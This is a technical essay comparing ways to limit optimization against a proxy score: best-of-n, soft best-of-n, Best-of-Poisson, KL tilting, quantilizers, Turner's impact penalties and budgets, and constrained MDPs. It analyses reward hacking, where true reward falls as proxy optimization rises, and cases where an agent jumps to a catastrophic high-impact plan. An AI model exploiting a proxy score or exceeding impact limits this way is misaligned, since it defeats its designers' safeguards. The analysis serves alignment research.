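Best-of-n is close to Boltzmann tilting when scores are uniformly distributed, but the two can differ greatly when scores are uneven. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, which have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.23 nats and an expected score of 0.419, while Boltzmann tilting with the same divergence has an expected score of 0.534. Best-of-10 uses only the order of the scores, so it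 raises the probability of the middle response from 0.2 to 0.54, even though that response scores only slightly higher than the worst.

The remedy in that paper is soft best-of-n, which draws n samples and returns one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(U/β). As β falls to zero it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as n grows with β fixed it approaches Boltzmann tilting. The KL divergence from the tilted policy to the soft best-of-n policy is at most

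ln(1 + χ²/n),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the tilted policy from π0. For uniform scores and β = 0.1, χ² is about 4, so 400 samples bring the two within 0.01 nats. If the designer knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee requires about 550,000 samples for the same accuracy.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that soft best-of-n, however few samples it uses, never diverges more from π0 than the Boltzmann tilt with the same β. The paper also gives an estimate of an upper bound on this divergence, which is ln n minus the entropy of the n selection probabilities. If four samples have selection probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the estimate is 1.386 − 0.940 = 0.446 nats. Averaged over many sets of samples, the estimate is at least the true divergence of soft best-of-n and exceeds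 the tilted policy's divergence by less than ln 2. An earlier bound used only the range of the scores. For uniform scores and β = 0.1, it approaches 10 nats as n grows, while the true divergence approaches 1.30 nats.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method with one setting instead of two. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many samples. For uniform scores its density ratio is

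(μu + 1) · exp[μ(u − 1)],

which is largest at the top, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of samples. At the same expected score, its KL divergence exceeds that of Boltzmann tilting by at most 0.007 nats. With μ = 9 the excess is about 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for best-of-10.

The continuous setting is probably more useful than this small improvement in efficiency, because it lets Best-of-Poisson meet any budget. Best-of-n jumps from 0 nats at n = 1 to 0.19 at n = 2 and 0.43 at n = 3, so a designer with a budget of 0.1 nats can't use best-of-n.

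### Where more optimization lowers the true reward

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In their toy example, the proxy score u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. The true reward peaks at u = 0.923 and falls to zero at u = 1. Its expected value under the base distribution is 0.187. The table gives the best setting of each rule, with the quantilizer added for comparison.

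| Rule | Best setting | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.135 | 2.00 | 7.4 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-n | n = 12 or 13 | 1.57 or 1.64 | 12 or 13 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 12.4 | 1.60 | 13.4 | 0.67 |
| Boltzmann tilting | β = 0.074 | 1.61 | 13.5 | 0.67 |

The thresholds of the last three rules are nearly equal in nats, so a designer who found one could convert it into the others. The quantilizer's threshold is at a higher KL divergence and a lower ratio cap, and the designer could not have predicted it from the others on either scale.

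With the best choice of q, a quantilizer gets at least as much expected true reward as any rule whose density ratio never falls as rank rises. Any such rule, including best-of-n, is a mixture of quantilizers with different values of q, so its expected true reward is an average of theirs and can't exceed the highest of them. A quantilizer with a poorly chosen q can do worse than best-of-n. With q = 0.01, the expected true reward in this example is 0.16, which is worse than not optimizing. Best-of-100, which has the same ratio cap, gets 0.27, and best-of-271, which has the same KL divergence, gets 0.11.

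Khalaf and colleagues find the threshold by collecting true scores for a sample of responses and solving for the setting at which the expected true reward stops rising. They argue that, for any bounded true reward, its expected value can change direction only once as the setting changes. This holds if the true reward has a single peak, but not in general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.6 and 0.7 and for the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n, its expected value is 0.13 at n = 2, 0.02 at n = 20 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so a search that stopped at the first peak would miss the later, higher values.

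One experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the highest-scoring ones. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. A second experiment trained small proxy models on preferences from a larger reward model, which served as the true reward. Where true reward declined, tuning β avoided the decline, but some proxies were so poor that the best setting was to leave the base distribution unchanged. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise found that soft selection helps most when the proxy is poor.

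## Whether a divergence coefficient fixes a divergence budget

A KL penalty with coefficient β and a KL budget δ both produce a tilted policy. For a fixed score U and base distribution π0, each β usually gives one δ, and most budgets have one matching β. This conversion depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, unlike the conversions between q, n and nats.

### The best score within a KL budget

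The derivation of Boltzmann tilting showed that, for any policy π and any β,

E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β),

where π_β is the tilted policy and Z is the average of exp(U/β) under π0. Dropping the last term can only raise the right-hand side, so any policy with a divergence of at most δ satisfies

E_π[U] ≤ β ln Z + βδ.

This bound holds for every β, including the β that makes it smallest. If the tilted policy for some β has a divergence of exactly δ, its expected score equals the bound. Therefore

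best score under budget δ = the minimum over β > 0 of β ln E_π0[exp(U/β)] + βδ.

For the three actions with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores 0, 0.5 and 1, a budget of 0.297 nats gives a bound of 0.609 at β = 1, 0.532 at β = 0.5 and 0.603 at β = 0.25. The minimum is at β = 0.5, the coefficient whose tilted policy uses exactly this budget.

Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, point out that the function being minimized is convex in β, so any local minimum is global and a simple search can find it. The search needs only the scores of samples from π0. But when β is small, a few very high scores dominate the average of exp(U/β), and a modest sample may miss them.

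### Why KL falls as β rises

Write θ for 1/β and Λ(θ) for ln E_π0[exp(θU)]. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, use this function to find the largest loss a portfolio could expect if the true distribution lies within a given KL divergence of the estimated one. With a score in place of the loss, their formulas describe the tilted policy:

expected score = Λ′(θ), and KL = θΛ′(θ) − Λ(θ).

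Differentiating both with respect to θ gives

rate of change of the expected score = Λ″(θ), and rate of change of KL = θΛ″(θ).

Λ″(θ) is the variance of the score under the tilted policy, which is positive unless every action has the same score. KL therefore rises with θ, which means that it falls as β rises. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the extra score per extra nat:

Λ″(θ) / [θΛ″(θ)] = 1/θ = β.

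Economists call such a rate a shadow price. In the example with β = 0.5, increasing the budget from 0.297 to 0.307 nats raises the best expected score by about 0.005.

Breuer and Csiszár also show how to find the answer on a graph. The best score is the slope of the line that starts at −δ on the vertical axis and just touches the curve Λ(θ). The line touches the curve at θ = 1/β.

### Budgets without a matching coefficient

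The conversion can fail at either end of the range of scores. Suppose the top-scoring actions have a combined base probability p. As β falls towards zero, the tilted policy approaches π0 restricted to those actions, and its divergence approaches ln(1/p). Any larger budget is slack. The extra nats can't raise the score, so their shadow price is zero and no positive β matches the budget. In the three-action example, only C has the top score, with a base probability of 0.1, so every budget above 2.303 nats is slack.

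Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler prove that a budget of ln(1/q) has a matching β exactly when the top-scoring actions have a combined base probability below q. Otherwise, the best policy within the budget takes only top-scoring actions, and so does a q-quantilizer.

If the score has a heavy upper tail, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite for every β, so no tilted policy exists. Breuer and Csiszár prove that the best achievable average score is then infinite under every budget above zero, as in catastrophic Goodhart.

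Scores that exceed x with probability e^(−x) fall between these extremes. For these scores, tilted policies exist only when β is above 1. Every budget, however large, has a matching β in that range, but the penalized objective has no upper limit when β is 1 or less.

Another case from Breuer and Csiszár shows that a single coefficient can match many budgets. Suppose scores start at 1 and have a density proportional to e^(−x)/x³. The tilted policy for β = 1 has an expected score of 2 and a divergence of 0.483 nats, and no tilted policy exists for any smaller β. With a budget of 1 nat, policies can get arbitrarily close to an expected score of 2.517 but can't reach it. The policies that come close combine the tilt for β = 1 with a very small chance of a very large score. All budgets above 0.483 nats have the same shadow price of 1, so a designer who sets β = 1 gets a divergence of 0.483 nats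 and can't get more by adjusting the coefficient.

### One coefficient on different tasks

Even where a KL coefficient can be converted to a KL budget, the conversion changes from one prompt to the next. Suppose a grader scores a language model's answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the KL coefficient is 0.1.

| Chance of a right answer under π0 | KL with β = 0.1 (nats) | Chance of a right answer with β = 0.1 | β that uses a budget of 1 nat |
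|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | over 99.9% | none (slack) |
| 50% | 0.69 | over 99.9% | none (slack) |
| 1% | 4.56 | 99.6% | 0.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.71 | 69% | 0.13 |
| 1 in a million | 0.19 | 2.2% | 0.086 |

The same β can produce a divergence of anywhere from 0.11 to 5.71 nats, depending on the question. On easy questions, the model needs to change little to answer correctly every time. On a question it solves once in 10,000 attempts, always answering correctly would require a divergence of 9.2 nats and incur a penalty of 0.92. This is slightly less than the reward of 1, so the model changes a lot. On a question it solves once in a million attempts, the penalty would be 1.38, which exceeds the reward, so the model changes little.

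Training normally uses one β for all prompts. Mroueh writes the matching constraint as a limit on the KL divergence averaged over prompts, with a single multiplier chosen so that the average equals the budget. If the model answers half the prompts correctly 50% of the time and the other half once in 10,000 attempts, β = 0.1 corresponds to an average budget of 3.2 nats, but neither kind of prompt has a divergence near 3.2. A single β uses the average budget most efficiently, because an extra nat raises the score by the same amount on every prompt, but it doesn't protect every prompt equally. A designer who wants the same limit on each prompt needs a different β for each, or a hard constraint.

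### Conditional and entropic value at risk

Financial mathematicians reached the same minimum from another direction. Ahmadi-Javid's *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) starts from the Chernoff inequality, which bounds the probability of a score of at least x:

P(U ≥ x) ≤ E_π0[exp(U/β)] · exp(−x/β).

Setting the right-hand side equal to q and solving for x gives

x = β ln E_π0[exp(U/β)] + β ln(1/q).

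This is the earlier bound with δ = ln(1/q). Minimizing it over β gives the entropic value at risk, which is the lowest score for which the inequality guarantees that a base sample has at most probability q of reaching it.

The quantilizer's counterpart is the conditional value at risk, another name for the average value-at-risk discussed earlier. It is the mean of the top fraction q of scores. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, gives a formula for it, often called the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

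conditional value at risk = the minimum over C of C + (1/q) · E_π0[max{U − C, 0}].

The formula follows from the ratio cap. For any number C, a policy's expected score is at most C plus its expected excess over C, and the cap limits that excess to 1/q times its value under π0. The quantilizer reaches this bound when C is its threshold. With uniform scores and q = 0.1, the bound is 1.000 at C = 0.8, 0.950 at C = 0.9 and 0.9625 at C = 0.95. Minimizing the bound over C therefore gives both the threshold, 0.9, and the quantilizer's expected score, 0.950.

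The entropic value is always at least as large as the conditional value. The table shows the difference between them at q = 0.1, which corresponds to a KL budget of 2.303 nats.

| Score under the base distribution | Conditional value at risk (quantilizer) | Entropic value at risk (KL budget) | β that uses the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.037 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.755 | 2.146 | 0.466 |
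| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.303 | 4.890 | 1.257 |
| 1 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 0.100 | 0.641 | 0.193 |

For small q and uniform scores, the quantilizer falls short of a perfect score by q/2 and the KL-limited policy by about q/e, so the choice between them hardly matters. But when the right answer is rare, the KL-limited policy scores more than six times as much as the quantilizer.

Each row also needs its own formula for β. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) reports that researchers previously had an explicit formula for the entropic value only for the normal distribution, and derives formulas for the exponential, gamma, Poisson and several other distributions. You can't convert a budget into a coefficient just by knowing that a score has a mean of 1.

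Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler describe a user of the entropic value as more conservative, because that user prepares for a larger loss. For an AI system, the same inequality has the opposite meaning, because a looser restraint allows a higher proxy score.

### A penalty on the logarithm of the largest ratio

A KL budget and a KL penalty lead to the same policies because KL is convex, meaning that the divergence of a mixture of two policies is never above the average of their divergences. The logarithm of the largest density ratio, which appeared as the α = ∞ case of Taylor's objective, is not convex.

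If the penalty is γ times that logarithm, the best policy is a quantilizer, and the problem reduces to choosing q. Let m(q) be the mean score of the top fraction q and t(q) its threshold. The objective and its derivative are

m(q) − γ ln(1/q), and [γ − (m(q) − t(q))]/q.

The derivative is zero when the mean of the top fraction exceeds its threshold by γ. For uniform scores this gap is q/2, so q = 2γ, as before.

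For exponential scores the gap is always 1, whatever q is, and the objective becomes

1 + (1 − γ) ln(1/q).

If γ is above 1, the best choice is q = 1, the base distribution. If γ is below 1, a smaller q is always better, so the system pushes q as close to zero as it can. At γ = 1, every q is equally good. No coefficient makes q = 0.1 the unique best choice, although a designer could impose it directly as a ratio cap of 10.

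The same failure can occur with bounded scores. If π0 answers a question correctly 1% of the time, keeping π0 scores 0.01, and always answering correctly scores 1 − 4.605γ after the penalty. These are equal at γ = 0.215. A policy with a largest ratio of 10 is right 10% of the time, but at that γ it scores −0.395 after the penalty. As γ falls past 0.215, the best policy jumps from 1% to 100% correct.

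A higher price does at least never make the best policy diverge more, whatever the divergence is. Let policy 1 be best at price γ₁ and policy 2 at a higher price γ₂, with expected scores E₁ and E₂ and divergences D₁ and D₂. Then

E₁ − γ₁D₁ ≥ E₂ − γ₁D₂, and E₂ − γ₂D₂ ≥ E₁ − γ₂D₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (γ₂ − γ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, so D₁ is at least D₂. The proof does not rule out jumps in the divergence, and a budget inside a jump has no matching coefficient.

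Mixing two policies shows where the jumps come from. The base distribution has a largest ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a largest ratio of 100, whose logarithm is 4.605. Following each policy half the time gives a largest ratio of 50.5, whose logarithm is 3.92. The mixture's expected score is the average of the two scores, but its penalty of 3.92 is well above the average of the two penalties, 2.30, so the objective favours one of the two original policies over the mixture. By contrast, the mixture's KL divergence is 1.64 nats, which is below the average of the two policies' KL divergences, also 2.30.

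Van Erven and Harremoës prove a weaker property, quasi-convexity, for Rényi divergences of every order, which means a mixture's divergence is never above the larger of the two original divergences. Mixing two policies within a budget therefore gives a policy that is also within the budget. This is enough for the budget version of the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that a penalty can reach every budget.

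Penalizing the ratio itself instead of its logarithm restores convexity. In the mixture above, the largest ratio, 50.5, is exactly the average of 1 and 100. If the coefficient is c, the best q satisfies

q · [m(q) − t(q)] = c.

Choosing q = 0.1 now requires c = 0.005 for uniform scores and c = 0.1 for exponential ones. The repair does not fully work for the question with a 1% chance of a right answer. At c = 0.01, every ratio cap from 1 to 100 gives the same penalized score, so the policy with a cap of 10 is one of many tied solutions, and at any other c it is not a solution.

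### Sriraman and Block's penalty

Another penalty reproduces a ratio cap exactly, and its coefficient needs hardly any tuning. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, penalize the probability that a policy places above a cap of M:

E_M(π ‖ π0) = Σ max{π(a) − M · π0(a), 0}.

For example, the policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 exceeds a cap of 3 only at C. The cap allows 0.3 there, so the policy's E_3 is 0.1.

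If scores lie between 0 and R_max, Sriraman and Block prove that when the coefficient on E_M is at least R_max, the best policy is exactly the top 1/M of the base distribution, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They use Lagrange multipliers, but the result also follows from moving probability between actions. Each action has a cap of M times its base probability. Any probability above a cap can be moved to actions that are still below theirs, because the caps add up to M and the probabilities add up to only 1. Each unit of probability moved lowers the expected score by at most R_max and reduces the penalty by at least as much. A best policy therefore exists that never exceeds the caps, and the quantilizer has the highest score among such policies.

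Doubling the coefficient from R_max to 2R_max has no effect, while doubling M halves q. M therefore controls the divergence, as β does in a KL penalty, and the coefficient only has to be large enough to enforce the limit M sets. With uniform scores and M = 10, any coefficient above 0.1 is large enough, because moving probability from the best action to the threshold lowers the score by at most 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.05, half the probability spreads over scores above 0.95 at a ratio of 10, and the other half goes to the very best actions with no limit on their ratio. No coefficient is large enough if scores have no upper bound.

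To approximate this policy, Sriraman and Block draw N responses, keep the top N/M (rounded up), and return one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, they pick from the best 50. Increasing N makes the approximation more accurate without loosening the cap, whereas in best-of-N, N sets both.

They measure performance by win rate, the probability that a response beats one from the base model according to the true reward, with ties counting half. Let ε be the average disagreement between the proxy and the true reward about which of two base responses wins. Compared with any target policy π*, their method's shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

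E_M(π* ‖ π0) + M · ε + 1/N.

The first term grows if M is too small to imitate the target, and the second grows if M is large enough to exploit the proxy's errors. Suppose ε = 0.001 and the target samples from the best 5% of responses, so its density ratio is 20. Without the constant and the 1/N term, the bound is 0.51 for M = 10, 0.02 for M = 20 and 0.10 for M = 100.

The corresponding bound for best-of-N contains the term N · ε · ln(1/ε), which exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall, above about N = 145. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N still comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee available to any method that only samples and scores. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain more popular than their own method, because theirs needs a well-chosen M.

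Their result is more favourable to best-of-n than the analysis in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which measured expected true reward. They also show that the chi-squared method from that paper can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate. But a win rate counts a catastrophic response as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small ε can't guarantee a small loss of expected reward. The exact ratio cap is the part of their work that is useful for preventing rare disasters.

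### Controllers that hold KL near a target

Developers have often tuned β by trial and error. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, compared KL coefficients and found that human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Those values are specific to that paper's reward model and prompts.

A fixed β can also give inconsistent results on a single task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. The theory gives the divergence of the best policy, and a training run may stop well short of it. For some experiments the researchers therefore adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. Their controller calculates the relative error

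e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + K·e, where K sets the speed. With K = 0.1, β changes by at most 2% per update.

This kind of controller solves the minimization at the start of the section. The slope of β ln Z + βδ with respect to β is

δ − KL(π_β ‖ π0).

When the divergence is above the budget, the slope is negative, so raising β moves it towards the minimum. When the divergence is below the budget, lowering β moves it towards the minimum. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by exp[K(KL − target)]. If K = 0.1 and the divergence is 3 nats above the target, β rises by 35%.

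Controllers of this type remain in use. *ClaHF* (2026) applies one to classification models. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses one to keep the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20. Its controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. This is a standard engineering design, and it settles faster than a controller that responds only to the current error. It can set β from 0.001 to 100, which suggests that the right value was hard to predict.

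A controller can't reach a slack budget. If the model already answers half the questions correctly and the target is 1 nat, β falls to its lower limit while the divergence stays below 0.69. A controller for the log-ratio penalty would have a worse problem on the question with a 1% chance of a right answer, because γ would keep crossing 0.215, and each crossing would switch the best policy from one extreme to the other.

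Most controllers also use a single β for the whole batch of prompts. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each training example. It estimates how the model would behave under a slightly higher or lower β by combining outputs that training already computes from the current model and the reference model.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a task where nobody can calculate the right coefficient beforehand. They train a small model by reinforcement learning, then reward a larger model for responses that the training made the small model more likely to give. By the tilting formula, this reward equals the small model's original reward divided by its own β, plus a constant for each prompt. Neither quantity can be determined from the two trained models, so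 the scale of the new reward is unknown. Their controller raises the larger model's coefficient by 1% when the average reward is positive and lowers it by 1% when the average is negative, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5. The controller has no target divergence, so it doesn't enforce a budget.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty, including one that used rule-based rewards and another that trained long chains of reasoning. These successes are consistent with the poor results for β = 0 in the InstructGPT paper, because a rule that checks an answer is usually harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences.

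*LoGRA* (2026) sets KL budgets without a coefficient, but applies them to each update rather than to the total distance from π0. Averaged over two runs per setting, accuracy late in training was 71.0% with a budget of 0.00015 per update, 63.4% with a budget ten times as large, and 70.3% with no KL control. The two budgets differ by 7.6 points, but the smaller budget's 0.7-point gain over no control is too small to mean much with only two runs.

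## Whether an impact weight fixes an impact budget

For most scores, a KL budget has a matching coefficient, so a designer can impose either one and get the same policy. For impact, the budget is a limit B on how much a plan may change the world, and the coefficient is the impact weight λ. A designer who knows how much impact is acceptable can't always convert that limit into a λ, because the budget sometimes selects a plan that no λ selects.

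### Turner's two rules

Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, compared the two rules for an agent that chooses from a finite list of plans. Each plan has a score U and an impact d:

- Budget: choose the highest-scoring plan with d ≤ B.
- Penalty: choose the plan with the highest U − λ · d.

Turner uses one letter, R, for both the impact budget B and the inverse penalty weight 1/λ, because raising either makes the agent bolder. But B is measured in units of impact and 1/λ in impact per unit of score, so a budget of 3 doesn't correspond to λ = 1/3.

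One of his examples is about odd jobs. The score is the pay in dollars and the impact is the time in hours, so λ is the value of an hour of your time. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, tending a garden $15 for one hour, and a newspaper round $45 for four hours. With a budget of at least one hour but less than four, you mow the lawn, and with four hours or more you deliver newspapers. With a penalty, you do nothing if an hour is worth more than $20, mow the lawn if it is worth between $8.33 and $20, and deliver newspapers if it is worth less than $8.33. You never tend the garden, because mowing pays more for the same time.

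If an hour is worth $10, mowing the lawn is a better choice than the newspaper round, even though the round pays $11.25 an hour on average. The round pays $25 more than mowing but takes three more hours, which are worth $30.

Turner proved that the same comparison applies to any list of plans. The agent prefers a plan with a higher score and a higher impact when

λ < (extra score)/(extra impact).

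As λ falls, the first optimal plan is the one with the lowest impact, or the highest-scoring of these if several tie. The next is the higher-scoring plan with the largest ratio, measured from the current plan, and the same rule gives each later plan. The ratio falls at each step, as it did from $20 to $8.33. Each of these plans is optimal over one unbroken range of λ, and the last is the plan that an agent with no penalty would choose.

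Every plan in this sequence also becomes optimal at some budget, in the same order. But varying the penalty weight can miss plans that are optimal at some budget.

### A plan that no weight selects

Suppose an agent has three plans.

| Plan | Score | Impact | Penalized score, λ = 1 | Penalized score, λ = 2 | Penalized score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
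| Large | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

A budget of 3 selects the middle plan, but no penalty weight λ does. The middle plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 4/3, and it beats the large plan only if λ is above 3. As λ falls below 2, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to the large plan.

A graph with impact on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis shows why. Each plan is a point, and plans with equal penalized scores lie on a straight line with slope λ. The agent chooses the plan on the highest such line. That plan always lies on the upper boundary of the points' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Here that boundary is a straight line from the origin to the large plan. Its height is 6 at an impact of 3, so the middle plan, with a score of 4, lies below it and no λ selects it. If the middle plan scored 7, it would be the best choice for any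 λ between 1.5 and 2.33.

Lowering λ therefore reaches every useful plan when returns diminish, as with the odd jobs, but skips plans when a larger impact brings a better return. Turner prefers the penalty, partly because it tends to place catastrophes later in the sequence. But in the three-plan example, if the large plan is a catastrophe, a designer who slowly lowers λ sees the agent go straight from idling to catastrophe, while one who slowly raises the budget reaches the middle plan first.

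A large enough weight can keep the agent within a budget, as the paperclip version of Turner's penalty does. If no plan scores more than 10 above doing nothing, λ = 10/B is large enough. For B = 3 this gives λ = 3.33, and the agent does nothing, so it stays within the budget but uses none of it. The method needs a limit on scores, which Turner assumes. Without one, as a commenter on the post pointed out, a penalty would allow a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which a budget would block.

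He also gave a condition under which some λ is guaranteed to work. Suppose the satisfactory plans score between 0.4 and 0.7 and have an impact of at most 1, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. If λ is below 0.3, the plan that scores 0.7 beats every plan that scores less than 0.4. A catastrophe can score at most 0.6 more than a satisfactory plan and has at least 9 more units of impact, so it can win only if λ is below 0.067. Any λ between 0.067 and 0.3 therefore gives a plan that scores at least 0.4 and isn't a catastrophe.

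The top of this range is 4.5 times the bottom, so a designer who starts above it and divides λ by less than 4.5 each time can't skip it. A starting value of λ = 1 may already be too low if the unit of impact is large. A budget leaves more room for error, since any B from 1 to just under 10 is safe and lets the agent carry out a satisfactory plan.

### Randomizing between plans

If the budget limits average impact, the agent can do better than the middle plan by taking the large plan 60% of the time and doing nothing otherwise, for an average impact of 3 and an average score of 6. On the graph, mixtures of two plans fill in the line between them, so an agent that randomizes can reach every point on the upper boundary.

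The minimization that linked β to δ also works here. For any λ, no plan or mixture with an average impact of at most B can score more than

(best penalized score at λ) + λB.

For B = 3 this bound is 8 at λ = 1, falls to its minimum of 6 at λ = 2, and is 9 at λ = 3. The best single plan within the budget scores 4. The difference of 2 is called the duality gap, and randomizing between plans closes it.

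The same holds for agents that act over many steps. In a Markov decision process, the agent's action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds limits on the expected totals of other quantities, such as impact. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with some margin.

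The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which is the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected score and expected impact are both weighted sums of these shares. The possible occupation measures form a convex set, so for any two policies and any weighting, there is a third policy whose score and impact are the weighted averages of theirs. The graph of the best score against the budget is therefore concave, so every point on it is optimal for some penalty weight.

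Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits produce the same set of best trade-offs, but warn that the relationship between a particular weight and a particular limit isn't simple. In the three-plan example, the best average score is 2B for every budget B up to 5, so all budgets between 0 and 5 share the weight λ = 2.

The agent needs to mix at most one more deterministic policy than there are limits, a classical result restated in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026). Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference on problems with such limits. For a single limit, *Fast Adaptation of Activity Sensing Policies in Mobile Devices* (2016) mixes the best policy for a λ slightly above the critical value with the best policy for a λ slightly below it, so that the average meets the budget.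 Here the two policies have impacts of 0 and 5, so the agent takes the large plan with probability 3/5.

### What an average budget permits

The mixture has an impact of 5 in 60% of runs. If the designer chose a limit of 3 because anything larger breaks the equipment, the agent breaks it in all of those runs. The same average budget would also permit a plan with an impact of 3,000 once in 1,000 runs.

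Replacing the coin flip with a schedule doesn't help. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with one limit on long-run average cost, a nonrandom policy that rotates between actions is also optimal. The agent would still take the large plan, in exactly three of every five runs.

Averaging also lets safe situations offset risky ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, and a safety score that must average at least 0. An agent that starts on the right gains one safety point. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, which changes nothing, or move right, which earns a reward but loses a safety point. If the agent starts on the left two-thirds of the time, its best policy is to move in half of those cases, because the points gained from starting on the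 right then offset those lost by moving. If it always starts on the left, the constraint forbids it from moving at all. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the same two states to show that no single policy is best for every mix of starting points.

The post adds that randomness is hard to defend to customers or regulators because it makes decisions harder to explain and reproduce. But deterministic policies can score far worse, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

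A designer can instead require the limit to hold at every point in a run, given what has happened so far. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) analyses this stricter rule. Once the coin has selected the large plan, the expected impact is 5, so the mixture breaks a limit of 3. The paper proves that every policy in a permitted mixture must itself be permitted. The best of them scores at least as much as the mixture, so the agent gains nothing by randomizing. In the three-plan example, the agent under this rule again chooses the middle plan, which no λ selects.

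KL budgets avoid this difficulty because the best policy is already a spread-out distribution. If the base distribution gives the three plans equal probability, a KL penalty with β = 10 leads the agent to do nothing 19% of the time, take the middle plan 29% of the time and take the large plan 52% of the time. This doesn't make the KL penalty safer, since the agent still takes the large plan in about half its runs. Each plan has its own impact, so a single run can exceed an impact budget even when the average is within it. This can't happen with a KL budget, because KL divergence is a property of the whole policy.

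### Why the right weight isn't enough

At λ = 2, the penalized score is the same for doing nothing, taking the large plan, and every mixture of the two. An agent that maximizes this score may therefore take the large plan every time. The weight is correct for an average impact budget of 3, but maximizing the score doesn't limit the agent to taking the large plan 60% of the time.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a monitoring task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region that connects them. From the connecting region it has to move to one of the other two, and from either of those it can stay or go back. The robot can solve the task by choosing between its available moves with a fair coin. But with a weight on each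 requirement, it either spends half its time in the connecting region or stays permanently in one of the others, unless the weights make all policies score the same.

Their solution is to keep changing the weights while the robot works. A region's weight rises when the robot has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough. The robot then switches between policies that each violate the requirements, but the time it spends in each region satisfies them on average over the long run. The designer can't stop the updates and keep the last weights, because the robot would then stop switching. In the three-plan example, an agent with λ fixed at 1.99 always takes the large plan, and one with λ fixed at 2.01 always does nothing.

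### Adjusting the weight to meet a target rate

Overman and Bayati apply a similar idea to attainable utility preservation. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the Q-values in the penalty with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. It also replaces the no-op with a cautious baseline action.

At each step the agent chooses the action with the highest U − λ · penalty. The designer then records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 for the outcome and updates the weight:

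new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

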